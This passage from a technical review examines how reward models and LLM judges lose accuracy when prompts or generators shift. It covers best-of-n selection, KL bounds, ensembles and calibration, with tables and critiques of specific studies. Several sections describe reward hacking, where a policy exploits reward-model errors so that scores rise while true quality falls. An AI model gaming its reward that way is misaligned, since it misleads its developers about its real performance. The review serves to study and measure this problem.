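| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Mean | 83.8% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 78.2% |

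New generators lowered mean accuracy by 5.3 points, and new prompts lowered it by 0.3. Each effect was almost the same whether or not the other change had also been made, and the generator mattered more for all four base models. Of the experiments that change real generators, this one most strongly supports the view that response shift does more harm than prompt shift.

However, it compares a large change in responses with a small change in prompts. The new generators are a true response shift, but the new prompts are not a prompt shift because they come from the same dataset as the training prompts. A fairer comparison would have used prompts from another source, such as legal or medical questions, answered by the original 17 generators and labeled by ArmoRM.

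The pairs may also differ in difficulty. The original generators range from Pythia-12B, an early open model, to GPT-4, and a reward model can easily rank a response from GPT-4 against one from Pythia-12B. The four new generators are all small instruction-tuned models, so their responses are probably closer in quality. These closer pairs could account for some of the 5.3 points, and that part would remain even if the reward model had been trained on responses from the new generators. Hong and colleagues did not train such a reward model, so the size of that part cannot be determined from their data.

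Their main interest was a training method that penalizes batches whose scores do not sum to zero. It resembles the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues apply to each pair. With known prompts and new generators, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, or about a tenth of the mean accuracy loss. Another variant, which normalizes the scores, lowered accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.4 points with known generators and 5.5 with new ones. This difference shows why a familiar test set is a poor guide for choosing a method.

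### Weak and strong generators

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026) studies the response shift that occurs when a judge trained on responses from today's language models has to assess responses from better ones a few months later. The paper treats the judge's input as a question from one distribution and two responses from another, much like p(x) and μ(y|x), and varies the questions and responses separately.

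The questions come from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields including law and psychology. Both have known answers, so the labels do not depend on personal preference. The researchers drew 20 responses to each question from each of nine language models, which they divided into two groups by accuracy. On DeepScaleR, the weak generators, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, while the strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time. The models fell into the same two groups on MMLU-Pro.

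Each test pair contains one correct and one incorrect response from the same generator. If the responses came from different generators, a judge could learn that Llama-3.3-70B is usually right and choose the response in its style instead of checking the solution. Using a single generator also matches best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, where all the competing responses to a prompt come from one language model.

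The researchers trained three judges, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and never trained a judge on responses from its own base model. Each judge was free to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. GPT-4o supplied example evaluations, which the researchers sorted into correct and incorrect ones by the known answers. They used three training recipes:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the judge imitates the correct evaluations;
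- DPO, in which it learns to prefer correct evaluations to incorrect ones;
- a combination of the two.

Judges can favor whichever response comes first, so the study measures consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge chooses the right response in both orders. A judge that guessed at random in each order would score 25%. The figures are therefore lower than ordinary accuracies and are not comparable with those of Hong and colleagues.

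A(weak → strong) is the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses from weak generators and tested on responses from strong ones, and the other combinations are written the same way. The study's five measures are differences between these accuracies. The DeepScaleR columns cover nine judges (three base models with three recipes), and the MMLU-Pro column covers six because the Llama judge was not trained on that dataset. The test questions do not appear in the training data, except in the last row.

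| Measure | Definition | DeepScaleR, range in points | DeepScaleR, mean | MMLU-Pro, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(weak → strong) − A(weak → weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(strong → strong) − A(weak → strong) | 0.3 to 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| BackCompatibility | A(strong → weak) − A(weak → weak) | −3.3 to 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | A(strong → weak) − A(strong → strong) | −3.4 to 1.9 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
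| QuestionGen | unseen questions − seen questions, same generators in training and test | −10.2 to 0.6 | −4.9 | −2.8 |

Every judge trained on responses from weak generators was less accurate on responses from strong ones. The smallest drop in accuracy on DeepScaleR was 0.9 points, for Mistral-24B with SFT, and the largest was 6.2 points, for the same base model with the combined recipe. Neither model size nor recipe predicts the drop, and the researchers recommend measuring it for each judge.

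### Harder responses and unfamiliar responses

A FutureProof value may be negative because the judge is unfamiliar with the strong generators, or because their responses are harder for any judge to assess. For example, a strong generator's wrong solution to an olympiad problem might contain one subtle error in a page of correct algebra, which is harder to find than a mistake a weak generator might make in the second line.

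The study also reports results for the three base models before any training as judges. On unseen DeepScaleR questions, these untrained judges scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on responses from strong generators than on responses from weak ones. Their mean loss was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6 points for the trained judges, so training on weak responses did not make the judges more sensitive, on average, to a change of generator. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges scored between 28% and 41% and had less accuracy to lose. Still, FutureProof alone is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the loss.

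RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same strong responses, so the difficulty of the test pairs affects both. Training on strong generators improved every judge, by an average of 4.1 points on DeepScaleR. The gain was only 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT alone and 4.0 to 7.6 points with the recipes that use DPO. In the paper's text, the 7.6-point gain is attributed to Mistral-24B with DPO and used to infer that larger judges benefit more from new data. However, the paper's chart and detailed results show that gain for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. With DPO alone, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B gained 4.3, so the results do not support the inference.

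Judges lose more accuracy when they are trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones than in the reverse case. Judges trained on weak responses scored 4.1 points below those trained on strong responses when the test responses were strong. With weak test responses, the judges trained on strong responses were only 1.1 points behind. On MMLU-Pro, they did slightly better than the judges trained on weak responses, even when the test responses were weak. A judge trained on up-to-date data can therefore usually replace an older judge, even for assessing older language models.

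Differences in how subtle the mistakes are may explain this asymmetry too. A judge trained to find small errors in good solutions should also detect crude ones, but a judge trained mostly on crude errors may not have learned to follow an argument closely. The study did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by having mathematicians grade how obvious each mistake is, then comparing judges on pairs of equal difficulty.

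The researchers' selection of questions probably makes the measured shift smaller than the one a developer would see in practice. They kept a question for a given generator only if that generator's 20 responses included both correct and incorrect ones, and they used the same questions in the weak and strong test sets. This loosely resembles the shared distribution that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky use, and it keeps question difficulty from distorting the comparison. But it excludes problems that weak generators always get wrong and strong ones sometimes solve, which are often the reason a developer adopts a stronger language model.

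### Updating an existing judge

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new generator takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a smaller update. They started with the judges trained with DPO on weak responses to DeepScaleR problems and trained them for one more pass through the data, this time with strong responses. They conclude that judges updated this way do almost as well as judges retrained from scratch.

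Their accuracy figures suggest otherwise. The next table gives consistent accuracy on strong responses to unseen questions.

| Base model | Trained on weak responses | Updated with strong responses | Trained from scratch on strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The update raised the Llama judge's accuracy by 3.3 points and barely changed that of the other two. All three remained about 4 points below the judges trained from scratch. The paper plots 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points as the remaining advantage of retraining, but these values match the gains from the update, which suggests that the researchers subtracted the wrong pair of accuracies. If so, the small values show that the update did little, but the researchers took them to mean that retraining would add little more.

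The comparison is not a fair test of updating in general, because the judges trained from scratch made three passes through the strong responses and the updated ones made only one. The researchers also tried a lower setting of β, the DPO parameter that limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. With that setting, the short update raised the Llama judge's score on responses from the new generators by 4.5 points, but lowered Ministral-8B's by 1.7 and Mistral-24B's by 3.0.

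### Seen and unseen questions

The largest drop in the study came from changing the questions. Mistral-24B, trained on strong generators with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on new responses to questions from its training set and 71.1% on questions it had never seen. The mean drop on DeepScaleR was 4.9 points for new questions, compared with 3.6 for a move from weak to strong generators. This seems at first to contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that new prompts barely lower performance.

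Here too, the unseen questions come from the same collection as the training questions. The untrained judges did about equally well on both groups, with a mean difference of 0.3 points, so the loss must come from what the judges learned about particular questions during training. A judge that has repeatedly seen a problem with its correct solution may memorize the answer and can then choose the response that ends with the right number without checking the argument.

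Memorization would also explain why Hong and colleagues found so little effect. Many of their prompts are open-ended requests with no single answer to memorize, and each prompt contributed only one training pair. The DeepScaleR judges, by contrast, made three passes through 70,000 pairs drawn from at most 40,000 problems. The largest judge also lost the most under every recipe, averaged over the two training sets, which fits with memorization. The MMLU-Pro results fit less well, because the mean loss was only 2.8 points even though the judges made ten passes through the training data and a multiple-choice letter should be easy to memorize.

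QuestionGen is therefore better understood as accuracy gained on familiar questions than as accuracy lost on new ones. Almost every question in deployment is new, so a developer should expect the accuracy measured on unseen questions. The gain matters mainly when a company reuses its training prompts, for example by collecting preferences and then running reinforcement learning on the same set. Its judge would then appear more reliable during training than it is on users' questions.

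Even the comparison of sizes depends on which part changes first. The table averages results across the nine judges trained on weak responses to DeepScaleR problems.

| | Weak generators | Strong generators |
|---|---|---|
| Seen questions | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Unseen questions | 54.5% | 50.9% |

If the questions change first, the questions account for 4.6 points of the total loss and the generators for 3.6. If the generators change first, the generators account for 5.2 points and the questions for 3.0. The ranking depends on the order, as it did in the invented example in the first section. Averaged over both orders, the generators account for 4.4 points and the questions for 3.8, which is too close to say which is the greater problem.

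In the table, familiarity with the question added 4.6 points on responses from weak generators and 3.0 on responses from strong ones. These gains should be about equal if the judges remembered only the correct answers. The judges may also have learned the wrong answers that weak generators tend to give to particular questions, which would help less when a stronger generator makes a different mistake. Comparing pairs whose wrong answer appeared in training with pairs whose wrong answer is new would test this idea.

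### Ranking reward models by their disagreements

The studies above involve a few base models and generators. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten published reward models on responses from a pool of 20 language models. They collected prompts from six benchmarks, including ones for school mathematics, programming and general chat, and had a language model rewrite them into more varied and complex versions that the reward models were less likely to have seen in training. They then drew 1,000 prompts and generated five responses to each.

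Labeling every pair would take 10,000 judgments, so Luo and colleagues labeled only the pairs on which reward models disagree most. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models A and B, they looked for the pairs of responses with the largest value of

|[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|.

The value is large when A strongly prefers one response and B strongly prefers the other. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better in 450 such pairs, ten for each of the 45 combinations of reward models. On a sample of 200 pairs, its verdicts matched the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

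The reward models varied widely in how often they agreed with Claude. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed on 91.6% of its pairs, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model from the same developer, agreed on 24.9%. The OpenAssistant model from the translation experiment came eighth with 36.7%. Luo and colleagues report that this ranking differs substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark with fixed test pairs. They take this as evidence that fixed benchmarks overstate how well some reward models generalize.

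On most of the selected pairs, the two reward models prefer opposite responses, so one is right and the other is wrong. The average over all ten reward models therefore has to be close to 50% (it is 49.9%), and the percentages are not accuracies in the usual sense. A reward model with 24.9% agreement is usually wrong on the pairs where it disagrees most sharply with other reward models, but it may rank most ordinary pairs correctly. Rescaling can also affect the result, because a single extreme score shrinks all of that reward model's other score gaps. This changes which pairs enter the test even though the model's ranking of the responses stays the same.

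The prompts and the responses are both new to most of these reward models, which also differ in their training data. A reward model could rank low because of the new prompts, the new responses, or poor training that would also hurt its accuracy on familiar data. The pool could support a more controlled test because several generators answered each prompt. One could draw pairs from a single generator at a time, use the same prompts for all 20, and measure how each reward model's accuracy changes with the generator.

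## Responses from a policy trained against the reward model

The generators in the previous section differ from the training generators for reasons unrelated to the reward model. By contrast, when a policy is trained against a reward model, each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, even if the prompts stay the same. A response may score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

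To see how much overrated responses gain, write the reward model's score as r = q + ε, where q is the response's true quality and ε is the reward model's error. The policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty has a known form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(q(x, y)/β) · e^(ε(x, y)/β).

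Here π_ref is the starting model, β is the weight of the penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to". Quality and error enter the formula in the same way. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, but the reward model overrates one by 1 point, then training with β = 0.5 makes that response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

### Unfamiliar responses and selected errors

Training against a reward model can cause two separate problems. The policy may start to write responses unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model makes larger errors on such responses. Training also selects for high scores, which favors overrated responses even if the reward model's errors are no larger than before. Training the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's responses can reduce the first problem, but the second remains as long as the reward model makes any errors.

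Best-of-n selection shows the second problem on its own, because every candidate comes from the unchanged starting model. Suppose that a language model gives three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Kind of response | Share | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 75% | 5 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Overrated | 5% | 3 | 9 | +6 |

The reward model's average error is zero, and it correctly ranks 76% of pairs that contain two different kinds of response. Best-of-n returns an overrated response if any of the n candidates is overrated, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It returns a good response if no candidate is overrated and at least one is good, which has probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.75ⁿ.

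| n | Mean error, all candidates | Chance of an overrated winner | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean quality | Winner's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 19% | 7.11 | 6.12 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0 | 56% | 8.53 | 5.17 | 3.36 |
| 64 | 0 | 96% | 8.96 | 3.19 | 5.77 |

As n increases, the winning response's score keeps rising, but its true quality peaks and then falls below that of a random response. A developer who tested the reward model on random pairs of candidates would measure 76% accuracy at every n.

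Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set can raise quality even when the reward model makes errors. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, they contribute equally, on average, to the top score. With 16 responses, the top-scoring one is on average 1.25 standard deviations above mean quality and overrated by the same amount. With 64, both figures are 1.66. Whether quality rises or falls depends on how common large errors are among the highest-scoring responses, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

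Choosing the response with the highest reward favors responses that the reward model overrates, which can also make a training method look better than it is. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), on a family of open language models, plots the highest and the median reward among up to 100 responses to a prompt. The gap between them widens as the number of responses grows, and the report interprets it as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. But the same reward model is used to pick the response and measure the gain, so part of the gap comes from overrating the chosen response.

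### What the KL divergence measures

Researchers often track how far a policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that the new policy writes. For best-of-n, the usual expression is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the natural logarithm. It gives 0 for n = 1, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

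Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a language model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. They also show that the expression overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 16 this is 480δ. The expression is therefore nearly exact for long answers that the model almost never repeats, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

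The expression depends only on n, so it doesn't measure the quality of the reward model. Without ties, it gives the same value for a reward model that ranks every response correctly and for one that ranks them all in reverse. It also measures distance from the policy's starting model, which may differ from the generators that produced the responses in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty therefore doesn't directly address the reward model's own distribution shift.

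Best-of-n can only return responses that the starting model wrote, but reinforcement learning can produce a policy that often writes responses the starting model would almost never write. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning led to much higher KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did. A fall in quality during reinforcement learning could therefore come from selecting for high reward or from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

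### Equal accuracy and different choices

If reward models make different errors, they should select different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. For each model size, they pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task.

Reward models in each group had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points on Reddit summaries and 0.4 to 0.7 points on conversations with an assistant. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification because the preference data and the usual accuracy test don't determine how the reward model will behave elsewhere.

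Reward models with equal accuracy can still disagree on the held-out pairs. If their mistakes are independent, two reward models that are each right on 70% of pairs agree on only 58% of them. Some of the disagreement over the best of 16 responses may therefore not be caused by a shift.

During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each validation post every 2,000 training steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training proceeded, especially with a weak KL penalty and for reward models from different pretraining runs. The prompts were the same each time, so the change must come from the responses. The reward models may disagree more because the trained policy's summaries are less familiar to them, because the five summaries are closer in quality, or both.

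The scores of the winning responses are more direct evidence of selection. Each reward model scored its own best-of-n choices higher than the other reward models did. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that made the choices also overestimated them, while those from other runs scored them much lower. One would expect this if errors in the reward model that picks a response help that response win, and if reward models inherit some of those errors from pretraining.

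Averaging several reward models can reduce the errors they don't share. In the invented example, suppose one of five reward models gives the overrated response a 9 and the other four give it the correct score of 3. Its mean is 4.2, so it drops from first place to last. If all five make the same error, its mean stays at 9.

Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models for best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy exploited errors that all five shared, including a preference for certain lengths and formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when reward models share a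 bias, the policy resulting from the ensemble converges to the one that bias favors as the ensemble grows.

These win rates come from a larger reward model that was trained on the same preferences and may share some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on the preference data, as a judge. Its judgments showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences can miss some of the decline.

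### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

More comparisons of the starting model's responses may not solve the problem. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyze the case where the prompt distribution stays fixed and only the policy changes. They assume that the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Training then finds the parameters that fit best on the starting model's responses, but other parameters would generally fit better on the later policy's responses. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses would only locate the first set more exactly. The argument wouldn't apply to a reward model that could represent human preferences perfectly, because one set of parameters would then be best for every policy.

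They illustrate this with a toy task that has only one prompt, so the prompts can't shift. The responses are points on a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on pairs from the starting policy, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly as training changed the policy. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to the pairs that the current policy π would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

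[π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)],

where π₁ is the starting policy. This needs no new labels, and in the toy task it restored accuracy near the current policy.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested the method on Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. A policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with their method. But the method also changes the KL penalty to measure drift from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%. The new penalty therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain in this comparison.

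The reweighting was also very mild. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. Weights this close to equal leave the training data almost unchanged. The language results are therefore weak evidence that the original reward model had lost accuracy on the policy's responses, and the toy task is clearer evidence.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured accuracy separately on pairs from UltraFeedback and on pairs from the policy before reinforcement learning. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own pairs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while true quality stagnates or falls. Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the policy improved slowly if the model gave its responses nearly equal scores.

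Meta's annotators compared responses in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered preferences on responses from the latest versions of its chat model. *Llama 2* explains that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution", but does not measure how much accuracy the old reward model lost. The annotators also wrote a new prompt for each comparison, so the new data could correct for changes in the prompts as well as the responses.

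Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found no such decline in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated this reward model on answers from four other language models and then left it unchanged. They also checked each of the policy's 25,600 training responses against an answer key, which did not affect the reward.

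Over 100 training steps, the mean reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true share of correct answers. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, the reward should have risen relative to that share. The policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on separate test problems, about as much as a policy trained with the answer key.

The conditions favored the reward model. It had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, each answer was either right or wrong, and training was short. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that built the reward model. Still, their result shows that a reward model doesn't necessarily deteriorate as soon as a policy starts training against it.

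Changing the problems did more harm in these experiments than training the policy. Another run used only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy mostly failed, and added credit for correct steps. The reward model's mean estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. This gap did not come from the policy gradually learning to exploit the reward model, since the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the 50 training steps. As in most natural prompt shifts, the responses changed along with the problems, and most of them were now wrong.

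### Reward models built on a different language model

The choice of base model can matter more than benchmark accuracy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before reinforcement learning. They also used each reward model to select the best of 16 responses from this policy. The table leaves out three low-scoring reward models that served as controls.

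| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

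The reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 selection, but were the worst for reinforcement learning. With the same Tulu preference data, the Llama-based reward model produced a policy that scored 56.4, at least 3 points below every policy trained with a Tulu-based reward model. Both base models come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training.

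In best-of-16, the Llama-based reward models selected among the starting policy's responses better than the others did, so unfamiliarity with that policy can't explain this reversal. The problem must arise during reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, it may produce responses that a Llama-based reward model overrates. The reward model may also give scores that are hard to learn from, as with the accurate but slow teacher. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty, but they did not report the reward models' accuracy on the trained policies' responses, which would help to separate the two explanations.

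In another experiment, they gave 977 prompts to eight language models and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. A Tulu policy trained against a Llama-based reward model might therefore gain reward by imitating Llama's style, though nobody has tested this explanation. The preference would have less influence in best-of-16 selection, where all the candidates come from Tulu.

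The *Llama 2* report gives a different reason for matching the reward model to the policy. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that has less knowledge than the policy could reward false statements that it can't detect.

The results for reward models trained only on Skywork data are harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker performance to a difference between their training prompts and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. But the Tulu data also includes responses from the policy's own starting model, and the two datasets' preference labels come from different sources, so the loss of about 2 points could come from the prompts, the responses or the labels. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model,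 instead of using the published reward model directly.

### Closeness to the training data

A result in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unfamiliar responses are not the whole problem. If they were, keeping the policy's responses close to the reward model's training data should have made the scores more reliable. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, from a loose limit on drift (low β) to a tight one (high β). They then trained each version further on grade-school mathematics problems, against the average score of three small reward models.

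Distance here is the gap between a reward model's internal representation of a response and the average representation of the model's training examples. Responses from the policy with the highest β were closer to this average (0.163) than those from the policy with the lowest β (0.175). But the three reward models disagreed more about the high-β policy's responses. The standard deviation of their scores was 2.09, compared with 2.03 for the middle policy and 1.80 for the low-β policy. All three policies answered problems from the same collection, so new prompts can't account for the difference.

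This evidence is weak because it comes from only three policies, and three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The distances also differ by only 7%. Sahoo and colleagues appear to have measured distance before the final stage of training and disagreement during it, so the two measurements may describe different responses. Their conclusion also contradicts their measurements, because it attributes the disagreement to a high β pushing responses out of the reward model's training distribution.

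The paper's main claim, that a higher β leads to more reward hacking, is even less secure. Its measure of hacking divides the policy's accuracy by its accuracy in the first batch. For the low-β policy, this measure reached about minus 3 million, probably because the first-batch accuracy was zero.

Even so, distance from the average can mislead. Suppose half the training responses are about 100 words long and the other half about 500. A response of 300 words has the average length, but the reward model was not trained on any responses close to that length. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples would detect this gap.

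No measure of distance would detect the effect of selection alone. In the best-of-n example, the candidates come from the same distribution at every n, but the selected response's mean error grows from 0 to 5.77. To find such errors, developers need new judgments of the responses that the reward model scored highest, because a random sample of the candidates would contain few of those responses.

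## Confidence on responses from unfamiliar generators

Training depends on the size of a score gap as well as its direction, so a high-confidence mistake does more harm than a low-confidence one. If a reward model becomes less accurate on a new generator's responses but stays just as confident, its errors become more frequent and remain just as harmful.

### The cost of a confident error

Suppose the starting model writes two responses to a prompt equally often, and one is better. Two reward models both rank the worse response higher, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their score gaps are 0.20 and 2.94. The best policy under a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the worse response by e^(gap/β), which gives these shares after training:

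| Confidence in the wrong order | Score gap | Share of the worse response, β = 1 | Share of the worse response, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% |

Accuracy counts the confident error and the hesitant error equally, but with β = 1 the confident error raises the worse response's share by 45 percentage points and the hesitant error raises it by 5.

In best-of-n selection with one reward model, the two errors do equal harm because only the order of the scores matters. When developers average the scores of several reward models, the size of the error matters too. If two other models each score the better response 1 point higher, the average of all three still favors that response by 0.60 points with the hesitant error, but favors the worse response by 0.31 points with the confident error.

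Too little confidence is also a problem. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong answers 0.41, including credit for correct steps. Grading with an answer key would have produced rewards of 1 and 0. The smaller margin weakens the training signal that favors correct answers.

### Predicted and actual success for six generators

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, varied both the problems and the generator. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model whose score for a partial solution can be read as the probability that the solution will lead to a correct answer. They had each generator write eight solutions to each problem, and then eight continuations from every step of every solution. They estimated the true probability at each step as the share of its continuations that reached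 the correct answer.

The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that Park and colleagues treat as in-distribution, and from AIME, a harder contest whose 2024 and 2025 editions have 60 problems combined. The table gives the share of problems each generator solved in a single attempt and the ECE of the reward model's scores, in percentage points.

| Generator | Solved, MATH500 | Solved, AIME | ECE, MATH500 | ECE, AIME | Change in ECE |
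|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.4% | 27.9 | 23.6 | −4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 2.7% | 23.7 | 28.4 | +4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 9.3% | 15.5 | 40.1 | +24.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 8.9% | 9.8 | 35.5 | +25.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 7.8% | 13.1 | 47.6 | +34.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 14.1% | 11.0 | 50.8 | +39.8 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. In this study, harder problems hurt calibration more than a change of generator did. Moving from MATH500 to AIME raised the ECE by an average of 21 points, while changing the generator on the same problems shifted it by an average of 9 points on MATH500 and 13 on AIME.

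LeVine and colleagues found the opposite in the only other study here that varied both prompts and responses within one design. In their experiment, translating the posts improved calibration, and translating the summaries made it worse. The two prompt shifts have little in common, though, because translating a post leaves the quality of the summaries unchanged, whereas a harder problem makes most of the solutions wrong. R1-Qwen-7B's success rate fell by 61 points between the two sets, and the reward model's scores did not fall nearly as far. Llama-3.2-1B's success rate could fall by at most 23 points, which probably explains why its ECE barely changed.

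Park and colleagues conclude that the reward model overestimates weaker generators more. The MATH500 results support this, but on AIME the two weakest generators have the lowest ECE. ECE weights each confidence bin by its number of predictions. If all bins count equally instead, Llama-3.2-1B has the largest error on AIME, at 49 points. Most of its steps probably received low scores that were about right, while a few received high scores that were badly wrong.

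The differences between generators also reflect more than unfamiliarity. A process reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that will finish the solution, yet the chance of success depends on it. If one generator would succeed from a certain step 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, any single score is wrong by at least 30 percentage points for one of them, however familiar the text is. This problem doesn't arise for complete answers, which are right or wrong whichever generator wrote them.

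Park and colleagues also measured what overconfidence costs when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

A 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 2 attempts if each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct, and 44 if each has a 10% chance. In one experiment, the reward model scored each MATH500 problem before Llama-3.2-1B attempted it, and the score determined how many attempts Llama made, from 1 to 64. The original scores were so high that Llama made barely more than one attempt per problem and answered 22.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With recalibrated scores, it made 41 attempts on average and answered 46.2% correctly.

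### Differences between prompts from one source

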